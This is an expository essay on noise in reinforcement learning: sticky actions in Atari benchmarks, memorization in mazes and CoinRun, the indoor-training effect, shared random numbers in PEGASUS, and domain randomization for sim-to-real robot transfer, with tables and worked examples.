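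A small delay prevents exact replay. If a memorized game has 100 changes of action, the probability that all of them take effect on time is $0.75^{100}$, or about 3 in $10^{13}$. With the settings that Machado and colleagues used, a game could last 3,600 decisions. A single late action may do no harm, but the actions after it then apply to a slightly different situation. The delay also creates a history that is missing from the Brute's tree, so the algorithm has no record of what to do next. Hausknecht and Stone note that stickiness has no effect on a policy that always chooses the same action.

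Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning algorithms on five games, with and without sticky actions. One was DQN. The other, Sarsa(λ), learned a linear value function from hand-designed visual features. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training, after 50 million frames:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
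|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the highest score in two of the deterministic games but lost at least 62% of its score in every game once actions became sticky. DQN's score changes ranged from −11% to +2%. Sarsa(λ) lost up to 19%, so stickiness can also lower the score of an algorithm that, unlike the Brute, responds to the screen.

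### Other ways to add randomness

Earlier researchers had mostly varied the start of the game, either by making the agent wait for a random number of frames or by starting it from a random point in a human's game. Both methods leave the rest of the game deterministic. Machado and colleagues say that algorithms like the Brute still do well, presumably because they can memorize a separate sequence of actions for each start. If the wait is at most 30 frames, there are only 31 versions of the game. In Freeway, waiting has no effect. Human starting points also make scores hard to compare, since an agent that takes over late in Pong can no longer score the full 21 points.

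Another option is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones. This can be too harsh in a game such as Q\*bert, where one wrong jump sends the character off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick before landing and will probably avoid a second jump. Random frame skipping, which makes each action last for a random number of frames, also prevents exact replay, but the agent can't react until the action ends.

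### Catching memorization and helping an agent learn

Sticky actions are good at exposing memorized solutions, but they don't necessarily make learning easier. One of Machado and colleagues' design goals was to keep the games as difficult as before for agents that do not rely on determinism.

In practice, sticky actions usually lower scores. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) used *Dopamine*, their software package for reinforcement learning, to compare DQN with Rainbow, an improved version of it. Both typically scored lower with sticky actions, though Rainbow seemed to score higher with them in Space Invaders. Rainbow outperformed DQN with or without sticky actions, so the noisy games remained useful for comparing algorithms.

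Hausknecht and Stone tested two sets of neural networks that an evolutionary algorithm had produced for 61 Atari games. The first set had evolved in deterministic games, and the second in games where each frame had a 0.5% chance of a random action, or about one every three seconds. The second set scored lower in deterministic games but tolerated randomness better. Randomly repeating actions hurt the first set, which had memorized solutions, about as much as inserting random actions did, but had very little effect on the second. Random waits of up to 499 frames at the start of a game hurt both sets.

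The memorizing networks were not making a mistake, since their solutions were better for the deterministic games in which they had evolved. Their weakness matters only if the agent will later face a less predictable game.

Determinism can even make it easier to find high-scoring sequences of actions, the difficult part of learning. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that searches for these sequences by saving promising states of the game and restoring them later, so it doesn't have to reach them again by playing. It trains a policy with sticky actions only after the search, to match or beat the sequences it found. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, the search found sequences worth 24,758 points on average, and the final policies scored 43,791 with sticky actions. The previous best score under those conditions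 was 11,618.

The final policies outscored the original sequences in seven of the eleven games that went through both stages. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to finer optimization and to training on ten sequences per game, so the higher scores are not evidence that the noise helped. Go-Explore's success suggests that searching without noise and adding it afterward can be useful.

### Input noise as a penalty on slope

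Noise can nevertheless improve the solution that a learner finds. The clearest explanation comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to predict a known target $t$ from an input $x$. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analyzed what happens if each input receives fresh random noise $\xi$ during training while the target stays the same. Suppose there is one input, and the noise has mean zero and a small variance $\eta^2$. The network's output $y$ then becomes approximately

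$$y(x+\xi)\approx y+\xi y'+\tfrac12\xi^2y''$$

where $y'$ is the slope of the function and $y''$ its curvature. Subtracting $t$, squaring and averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big((y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big)\approx(y-t)^2+\eta^2(y')^2+\eta^2(y-t)\,y''$$

The terms proportional to $\xi$ disappear because the noise averages to zero. If the network is flexible and has plenty of data, its output at each $x$ differs from the average target there by only about $\eta^2$. The last term, averaged over the targets, is then of order $\eta^4$, which is small enough to ignore. That leaves the ordinary squared error plus $\eta^2(y')^2$, which penalizes steep functions.

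For linear functions, which have no curvature, the result is exact. Suppose the target equals $x_1$, which typically varies by about 1, and a second input $x_2=x_1/100$ carries the same information in a fainter signal. Without noise, a network can predict perfectly by giving $x_1$ a weight of 1 or $x_2$ a weight of 100. With independent noise of $\eta=0.1$ on both inputs, the expected squared error is 0.01 for the first solution and 100 for the second. Training with noise therefore leads the network to rely on the stronger signal, which makes it less sensitive to small disturbances later.

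For curved functions, Bishop's penalty overstates the effect, because the term he drops still influences which function is best. If the inputs are evenly spread and the target is $\sin(kx)$, the best function under noise is the same wave multiplied by $e^{-k^2\eta^2/2}$, the factor that also governs how payoffs are smoothed. The slope penalty alone would multiply the original wave by $1/(1+k^2\eta^2)$, which flattens it about twice as much when the noise is small.

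Bishop's formula does not apply directly to sticky actions, because they disturb where an agent ends up instead of what it sees, and the best action may change with its position. Noise still discourages solutions that depend on tiny differences, but it has little effect on those that rely on a strong signal, even if that signal is useless elsewhere. A maze's layout, for example, identifies the maze just as clearly after the agent slips one square to the left.

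### Memorized mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents would memorize mazes in this way. In the simplest version, an agent moved around a 9-by-9 room that was empty except for five objects. Two added 1 point each, two subtracted 1 point each, and the last added 0.1 points and ended the episode. The best possible score was 2.1, and an agent that took more than 200 steps lost a point. Each level had its own arrangement of objects. The researchers trained agents on 10 to 10,000 levels and tested them on others.

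The three best agents in each group averaged 2.1 on their training levels. On new levels, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. A perfect training score therefore did not show whether an agent had learned to play the game in general.

To measure pure memorization, Zhang and colleagues then made each object in each training level good or bad at random. An object's appearance no longer indicated its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual levels. Agents still averaged 2.0 on 1,000 training levels and 1.2 on 10,000, but scored about −0.1 on new levels.

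Adding 25% sticky actions, random starting positions or both during training did not prevent memorization. Scores on new levels improved somewhat, but in the simple room the agents still learned the random training levels almost perfectly. The same kinds of noise were also poor at detecting memorization. Agents trained without noise on just 10 levels still scored well on those levels when tested with it.

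Examples from individual games suggest why. When a sticky action pushed an agent one square off its route, it corrected course, probably because it had seen nearby positions in training. An agent trained on 10 levels got stuck in a corner when it started far from its usual position. But an agent that had memorized 1,000 levels with random rewards could find its way from a new starting position, because it had learned how to navigate as well as which objects to collect in each level.

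Increasing the stickiness did not improve the test. In the researchers' main version, the environment repeated the action that the agent had *proposed* one step earlier. Even with 99% stickiness, agents mostly acted one step late, and their scores fell only slightly. When the environment instead repeated the last action it had *carried out*, the same stickiness left agents standing still almost all the time, so they all failed, however well they had learned the game.

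### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in CoinRun, a video game they designed for this purpose. The character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose how many an agent would see. They trained each agent for 256 million steps and repeated the experiment five times. The percentage of levels solved was:

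| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

Cobbe and colleagues tested kinds of noise other than sticky actions on a set of 500 levels. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones improved results on new levels more than any of the standard remedies for memorization they tried, such as penalizing large weights or hiding parts of the image. Rewarding the agent for a more random policy helped about as much. Both kinds of randomness also slowed learning, so the researchers doubled the length of training.

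Noise helped more here than in the mazes, where it helped only a little. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a lot between environments and to be smaller in those that were already very random.

### Noise within a level and variety among levels

Sticky actions and random starts can leave memorization intact because they change how often each situation in a level occurs but add no new ones. An agent in one of the simple mazes can stand on at most 81 squares, and each of the four objects that do not end the episode is either present or gone, so ten levels contain at most 10 × 81 × 16 = 12,960 situations. Over roughly a billion training steps, an agent can see many of them thousands of times, and a network can learn a separate answer for each. Adding levels does create new situations, and eventually a general rule becomes easier to learn than all the separate answers.

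The number of levels needed depends on how much the agent has to learn. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of random starting conditions in simple physical tasks. About ten were enough for an agent to swing up a two-jointed pendulum from new starting positions, and five were enough for a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box at new locations. When the arm had to hit a specified one of five boxes, even 100 left a clear gap between training and test scores. Random starts added real variety in these tasks because they changed what the agent had to do, such as where to throw the ball.

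Variety can also improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, agents scored 14.0 on their training levels when trained on 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with no limit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels to teach skills useful in harder ones. Robotics researchers apply the same idea when they train agents in many simulators with different physics.

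### Current benchmarks

The ALE now uses sticky actions by default, but not in every version. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains it, stickiness is 25% in the environments labeled v0 and v5 and zero in v4, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that a rival program reached human level on all the standard Atari games at about the same time as Go-Explore, but under mostly deterministic conditions.

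Benchmarks that generate levels can test generalization more directly by keeping some levels out of training. Zhang and colleagues recommend this even when the environment is noisy. But held-out levels test only the kinds of variety that the generator produces. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so the test levels can't distinguish an agent that has learned to reach the coin from one that has learned to go right.

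Researchers can also change a game after an agent has trained on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests on HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games, many of them simplified. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with 25% sticky actions, but their performance dropped on most variations. Agents given a description of the objects on the screen lost the least performance, about 20% overall. IMPALA, which learns from pixels, remained above the human average on the modified games.

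## Whether to train with the noise an agent will meet

People often know roughly what noise an agent will face in use, such as how often a robot's wheels slip. The obvious approach is to train it with the same noise, because the best policy can depend on the noise.

### A path along a cliff

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by walking ten steps along the edge of a cliff or by taking a safe detour that costs 2 extra points. A fall costs 100 points and ends the trip. If each step along the edge carries a probability $p$ of slipping over it, the edge costs on average

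$$100\,\big(1-(1-p)^{10}\big)$$

An agent that takes the edge loses more on average than the detour's 2 points once the slip probability $p$ is above about 0.2%. At 1%, it loses an average of 9.6 points per trip, nearly five times as much as on the detour. An agent trained without slips never learns this, however long it trains.

Policy noise can teach a similar caution, depending on the algorithm. Q-learning and SARSA are two classic methods that store a value $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action and move it toward a target after each step. The targets are

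$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\quad \text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

In SARSA's target, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. Suppose the agent picks one of four actions at random on 10% of its steps, and one of the four leads over the edge. It then falls on 22% of its trips along the cliff. SARSA's value estimates include these falls, so the agent learns to take the detour. Q-learning computes values as if the agent will choose the best action from the next step on, so the agent learns to prefer the edge and keeps falling while it explores.

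Q-learning has found the better policy if the wheels don't slip after training. If they do, SARSA's safety margin helps, but only by luck, because the margin depends on how much the agent explored. When fewer than about 0.8% of steps are random, SARSA also learns to follow the edge. Both algorithms can learn to allow for slips if the training environment includes them.

### The indoor-training effect

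Matching the noise does not always work best in practice. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, tested two groups of agents in the same noisy games, one that had trained with the noise and one that had trained without it. They built 60 variants of three simplified Atari games (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout), small enough to list every state and calculate every transition probability. They then changed those probabilities to

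$$P'(s_j \mid s_i,a)=\frac{|S|\,P(s_j \mid s_i,a)+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_k\delta_{ik}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. They drew the numbers $\delta$ afresh before each game, from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread of 0.1 or 0.5. The game could then jump to states that the rules do not allow, with a ghost suddenly appearing across the maze, for example. The printed formula can produce negative probabilities. If these count as zero and the spreads are standard deviations, about 4% of moves lead to such a jump at the lower setting and 17% at the higher one.

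Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA with a table of values. They trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents per condition. In many variants, at both noise levels, agents trained without the added noise did better in the noisy games than agents trained with it. Bono and colleagues compare this to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the strokes without wind. The effect also appeared with ghosts that teleported and, by a smaller margin, when the computer's paddle in Pong behaved differently in training and testing. With 500 agents per condition, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the reported significance levels are a poor guide to how much the agents gained.

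In some variants, training with the noise was better. To find out why, Bono and colleagues measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two kinds of agent had explored. This share was larger on average where the noise-trained agents won. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono gives the example of a player who practices only forehands indoors and then needs a backhand outside. The rank correlation between this share and the difference in reward was 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. These positive correlations would contradict the explanation if the paper's definition of the difference were taken literally, so the researchers probably subtracted in the opposite order. A correlation also doesn't show that exploration caused the difference in reward.

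Even the "noise-free" games included randomness. In the basic Pac-Man, the ghost chose among its legal moves at random, which already gave the agents varied experience. The experiments therefore compare lower and higher levels of randomness.

The added noise also had little to do with what the agent chose, unlike slips beside a cliff. If every action leads to a random state with probability $q$, the expected value of the next state is

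$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big(V(s')\big)+q\,\bar V$$

where $\bar V$ is the average value of all states. The term $q\bar V$ is the same for every action. The factor $1-q$ makes distant rewards count for less, but often leaves the best action unchanged. An agent that trains without such noise misses little that it needs to know.

### Longer training and larger networks

Tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for the environment it trains in, given enough experience of every action and a learning rate that shrinks in the right way. Under these conditions, an agent trained in the noisy game should do at least as well there as any other agent. The indoor-training effect must therefore come from limited or imperfect learning, but more training does not always remove it.

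The cliff can produce the same effect. If the agent slips on 0.1% of steps, falls reduce the edge route's average score by 1 point, and the edge is the right choice. Suppose a learner treats the two routes as a single decision and tries the less favored one on 5% of trips. After each trip it moves its estimate for that route 5% of the way toward the result, the learning rate that Bono and colleagues used. One fall lowers the estimate for the edge by about 5 points, putting it below the detour. Recovering takes about 20 safe trips along the edge, and the learner makes only one such trip in 20, so it prefers the detour for roughly 400 trips. About 100 trips later it falls again. However long it trains, it prefers the wrong route around four-fifths of the time. An agent trained without slips chooses the edge and does better in the slippery world. A shrinking learning rate would solve this problem,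 because a single fall would eventually have little influence.

There is also some evidence from neural networks. Bono and colleagues found similar results on Pac-Man with DQN, using 50 agents per condition and 10,000 games each. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with different levels of noise in training and testing. After a million steps, the agents trained without noise were almost always best, even in noisy tests. When the noise was random pushes, training with strong pushes helped slightly in tests with strong pushes. This gain shrank when the researchers trained one of the algorithms, PPO, for up to two million steps.

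Balancing a pole is a task where there may be little to gain from matching. Near the balance point, the next position is roughly $x'=ax+bu+w$, where $u$ is the action and $w$ is a random push with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If being off balance costs $c\,x'^2$, the expected cost is

$$c\,(ax+bu)^2+c\,\sigma^2$$

The pushes reduce the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, so the best action is the same as without them. This argument does not apply to noisy observations, which can make it better to react less strongly. But agents trained with noisy observations scored almost nothing at every noise level tested, which suggests that they never learned the task.

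Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such failures happen. They trained simulated robots with SAC, an algorithm that learns action values and rewards the agent for acting randomly. Even mild observation noise badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks. One possible cause was loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to fit new data. They measured plasticity by adding random offsets to a trained network's outputs and checking how much of the resulting error further training could remove. On a four-legged runner, most of the runs that never beat a random agent had a catastrophic loss of plasticity, and noise made such losses more common. At the highest noise level, the value estimates of plain SAC also grew out of control, and training did not recover.

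Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped, and it helped more when observations were noisier. So part of the apparent harm from noise comes from the algorithm and can be reduced without making the environment less noisy. On the easiest task, a two-legged runner, noise left the networks more plastic on average, perhaps because it stopped them from settling early on a simple way of moving. *MDP Playground* (2019) reports that random transitions seemed to help A3C, an algorithm that may otherwise have explored too little.

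Clean training is still not safe by default. An agent trained without slips loses 7.6 points on every trip if the real slip rate is 1%, and a larger network would not help. Clean training is most promising when the noise rarely changes which action is best, or when the learner cannot cope with the noise.

### Reusing the same random numbers

Some of the cost of training with noise can be avoided while keeping the noise. To choose between two policies, a learner estimates the difference between their returns $X$ and $Y$, whose variance is

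$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

When two policies face independent luck, the covariance between their results is zero. If both face the same random numbers, good luck tends to help both, and part of the noise cancels when their results are compared. Suppose one policy wins 50% of its games and the other 51%. With independent games, the variance of the difference between their results is about 0.5 per pair of games, and a reliable comparison takes about 20,000 games with each policy. Now suppose that with shared numbers the better policy wins 3% of games that the other loses, and loses 2% that the other wins. The variance falls to about 0.05, and about 2,000 games with each policy are enough. Pollack and Blair's paired dice in backgammon worked on this principle.

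Sharing random numbers between runs can help even more when estimating gradients. A learner can estimate a slope by changing a parameter by 0.01, measuring the change in return and dividing by 0.01. If returns have a standard deviation of 1 and the learner averages 100 independent runs at each parameter value, the standard error of the slope is about 14. With the same random numbers and a smooth simulator, the two runs in each pair stay close together, so a smaller step does not magnify the error. In a chaotic system, the runs soon diverge and much of the benefit disappears.

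Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, built a general method on this idea. It needs a simulator that takes its random numbers as an input, so that the next state is $s'=g(s,a,p)$ for a known number $p$. The method draws $m$ *scenarios*, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers for the steps to come. It then scores every policy on the same scenarios:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R\big(s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

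Once the scenarios are fixed, a policy always gets the same score, so any standard optimizer can search for the best policy. The scenarios still include slips. One might have a slip at the fourth step of the cliff path, and another might have none. The policy does not have access to the random numbers that determine the slips, so it cannot be tailored to a particular slip.

A policy can still suit the chosen scenarios by chance. Suppose 1,000 worthless policies each have an independent 50% chance of winning in each scenario. The chance that at least one policy wins every scenario is 62% with ten scenarios and about one in a million with 30. For agents with two actions, Ng and Jordan show that the number of scenarios needed depends on how flexible the set of policies is, the accuracy required and how far ahead rewards matter, but not on the number of states. With infinitely many actions, this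 guarantee can fail. They describe a simulator in which every action has an even chance of success, yet for any finite set of scenarios, some action succeeds in all of them.

In Ng and Jordan's main experiment, 30 scenarios were enough to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides. The median distance ridden was between 0.995 and 1.07 km for every policy, compared with about 7 km for an earlier learning method. They also chose the policy's inputs by hand and allowed continuous steering, so the fixed scenarios may explain only part of the improvement.

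Fixing the random numbers gives up some smoothing. With 30 scenarios, a jump in the payoff becomes at most 30 smaller jumps instead of a slope. The numbers also can't be fixed for a real robot, because no one can make the same gusts of wind occur twice.

### Adding noise gradually

Another compromise is to start with little noise and add more as the agent improves. On the cliff, an agent that first trains without slips learns that the detour yields 2 less reward than the edge. When slips begin at a rate of 1%, its estimate for the edge soon falls below its estimate for the detour, and it switches to the detour. The early training does no lasting harm as long as the agent keeps learning.

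Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tried this with language models that handle tasks such as customer service and food delivery. The noise included vague or inconsistent requests from users and failed, incomplete or misleading results from software tools. Training began without noise. Whenever the success rate on noisy attempts came within 5 percentage points of the rate on clean ones, the researchers made the noise harder and more frequent, up to half of all attempts. They judged each attempt against others at the same task under the same kind of conditions, clean or noisy. This resembles sharing random numbers, since a failure counts less against an agent when its tools were unreliable.

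For the smaller of their two models, they compared several versions of the training on delivery tasks. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in some attempts, constant difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

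Training with noise in every attempt was worse than training with none, even in the noisy test. This resembles the indoor-training effect, but in a far larger network. Mixing clean and noisy attempts accounts for most of the improvement. Raising the difficulty over time added only 1.5 points in the noisy test. The scores suggest that each one covers about 400 attempts, and if so, that gain is smaller than the sampling error. However, the full method beat the same training without noise in all six task areas and with both models, by 1 to 7 points in noisy tests and 0.5 to 3 points in clean ones.

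For control tasks, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes adjusting the size of the environmental changes an agent must withstand during training. According to the paper, requiring it to withstand large changes from the start can make training unstable or the agent too cautious. Robotics researchers use a similar rule to automatically widen the range of simulated conditions as an agent improves.

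## Domain randomization

People who train a robot often don't know exactly which conditions it will meet. A simulated arm may be slightly too heavy, or its motors may respond too quickly, so a policy that works in the simulator can fail on the real machine. Roboticists call this mismatch the *reality gap*. *Domain randomization* means training a policy across many simulators with randomly chosen physical or visual parameters, in the hope that if it copes with all of them, it will also cope with reality.

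### Noise in an early simulator

The idea is older than deep learning. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, evolved small neural networks in simulation to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 cm across, and then ran them on the real robot. In one task the robot had to avoid obstacles, and in the other it had to approach a lamp. The simulator added either no noise, as much noise as the researchers had measured on the real robot, or twice as much. The researchers ran evolution five times per task and noise level. They then scored the behavior in simulation, and its match with the real robot's behavior, out of 10:

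| Simulator noise | Obstacles, quality | Obstacles, match | Lamp, quality | Lamp, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective scores from a few runs, but individual failures show what went wrong. Without noise, one network learned to circle the room by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because the network was blind on one side, it hit things. With double noise, another network came to depend on it. When the robot faced the lamp, its two light sensors were slightly too dim to drive it forward, and only random fluctuations pushed both over the threshold. On the quieter real robot, the same network jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

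In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) describe the work of Jakobi and colleagues as arguably the first transfer from simulation to reality in robotics. Early methods added noise to sensors and motors. Recent methods differ mainly by changing the simulator's own parameters, such as masses and friction.

### Random textures and random physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to vision. They trained a network on crudely rendered images to locate objects on a table. Each image had random colors and patterns on every surface, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects. Although the network had not trained on any real images of the task, it was off by only about 1.5 cm on average on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3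 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The number of different textures affected its accuracy, but random noise in the images made no clear difference.

Control is harder because physical parameters change what the robot should do. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm, for example, varied from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value. Most parameters stayed fixed within an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions varied at every step. The researchers then tested the policies on a real arm without further training:

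| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomization clearly helped, but the advantage of memory on the real arm is less certain, since the difference between 89% and 67% could be chance with so few trials. The policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time after the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

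Some parameters mattered much more than others. The success rate fell from 89% to 64% when training used fixed masses for the arm, to 48% with fixed puck friction, to 29% with a fixed time between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise.

### One step of memory

As with slippery hands in the counter game, an unknown parameter makes a task partially observable, and a policy with memory can work out its value. Suppose a controller has to bring a position $x$ to zero, and the position changes according to

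$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's action. The parameter $a$ is either −0.5 or 2.5, with equal probability, and stays the same for the whole episode. The controller sees $x$ exactly but doesn't see $a$.

A controller with a fixed linear gain $k$ chooses $u=-kx$, so each step multiplies the position by $a-k$. The position shrinks toward zero only if $a-k$ is between −1 and 1, which requires $k$ to be between −1.5 and 0.5 if $a=-0.5$, and between 1.5 and 3.5 if $a=2.5$. These ranges don't overlap, so every fixed gain is unstable for at least one value of $a$. The best compromise, $k=1$, still makes the distance from zero grow by half at every step, or nearly 58-fold in ten steps.

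A policy with memory can take any first action, see where the position goes, and calculate

$$a=\frac{x_{t+1}-u_t}{x_t}$$

as long as $x_t$ is not zero. It then chooses $u=-ax$, which brings the position to zero on the next step. If it starts at 1 and does nothing at first, the position moves to −0.5 or 2.5 and then to 0.

A nonlinear rule can sometimes work without memory. For instance, if every episode starts at 1, the position after the first action reveals $a$. When the starting point varies, the same position can occur with either value of $a$, so the controller needs a memory of its previous position.

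Memory is useful here only because $a$ stays constant. If the environment chose $a$ afresh at every step, the expected square of the next position would be

$$(x+u)^2+2.25\,x^2$$

which is at least 2.25 times the current square whatever the policy does. According to Muratore and colleagues, drawing physical parameters once per episode is the most common practice but has no rigorous theoretical justification. The example offers a partial one, since an agent can identify and correct for a constant parameter, while it can only tolerate one that keeps changing.

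### How much a policy with memory can lose

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove that this can work more generally. They consider a set of $M$ simulators with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. The real world $\mathcal M^*$ matches one of them exactly, but nobody knows which. Training finds the policy with memory, $\pi$, that has the highest average return over the set. The gap between simulation and reality is the return it gives up in the real world compared with the best policy there:

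$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\mathcal M^*}(s_1)-V^{\pi}_{\mathcal M^*}(s_1)$$

They also assume that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, so that no mistake is permanent. With $H$ steps per episode, the gap is then at most on the order of

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

The gap can be at most $H$, the episode length, and the loss per step shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer. If every pair of simulators has a state where some action has noticeably different effects, the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$. Without that condition, no policy can guarantee a gap of smaller order than $\sqrt{DMH}$.

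The proof starts with a policy that experiments to find out which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ relative to the optimum in each simulator. Then the policy with the best average return also loses at most $C$ on average. Its losses are never negative, because it can't beat the optimum in any simulator, so its loss in any single simulator is at most $MC$. The rest of the proof shows that such an experimenting policy exists with a small $C$.

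This result requires both memory and reversibility. Without memory, the agent never learns which simulator it is in, so in the worst case the loss grows in proportion to $H$. The same can happen if mistakes are permanent. An agent that must choose between two doors, one of which leads to an inescapable trap, can't find out which is which without risking the trap.

Chen and colleagues help explain why policies trained with randomization can transfer, but their bounds are too loose to predict how well they will. With $D=10$ and $M=5$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is smaller than $H$ only for episodes of more than 12,500 steps. Peng and colleagues trained with episodes of 100 steps. For continuous parameters, the analysis also assumes that simulators close to the real world give similar returns, and the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator that close.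 If each of ten independent parameters has a 20% chance of being close enough, that probability is about one in ten million. In practice many parameters hardly matter, so the true gap can be far smaller than the bound.

### When training leaves the rules uncertain

Domain randomization makes an agent uncertain about its environment on purpose. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that limited training has the same effect unintentionally. After an agent has trained on a few levels of a game, many different sets of rules may be consistent with everything it has seen. Even if a new level is fully visible, the agent does not know which of these rules apply. They call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part is a gap in the agent's knowledge and not something missing from the screen. If $\mathcal D$ is the training experience and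 $J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mathcal M$, the agent should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)}\big(J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big)$$

Domain randomization maximizes the same kind of average, but over a distribution that an engineer chooses.

Suppose an agent has to guess what a picture shows until it gets the answer right, and it loses a point for each wrong guess. The agent can see the whole picture, but its training only lets it assign a 60% probability to a shirt and 40% to a coat. A policy that depends only on the picture and always makes the likelier guess will keep repeating "shirt" if the picture shows a coat. If the game ends after 20 guesses, this policy loses 8 points on average. The best memoryless policy guesses at random, choosing "shirt" 55% of the time, and loses about 1 point on average. A policy with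 memory tries "shirt" and then "coat", and loses 0.4 points on average.

An agent that has memorized its training pictures has no reason to learn either of the better policies, because its first guess was always right during training. More training on the same pictures would not help. With randomization, the agent can learn to try something else after a failure, if the training environments differ in ways it cannot immediately see.

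### A robot hand and widening ranges

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known test of whether greater variety improves transfer. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience for the cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy controlled the fingers. The policy had memory, and the researchers widened its training conditions with a method they called automatic domain randomization:

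1. Each parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. The algorithm sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random and measures how well the policy does.
3. After enough such tests, it moves that end outward if average performance is above one threshold, and inward if it is below another.

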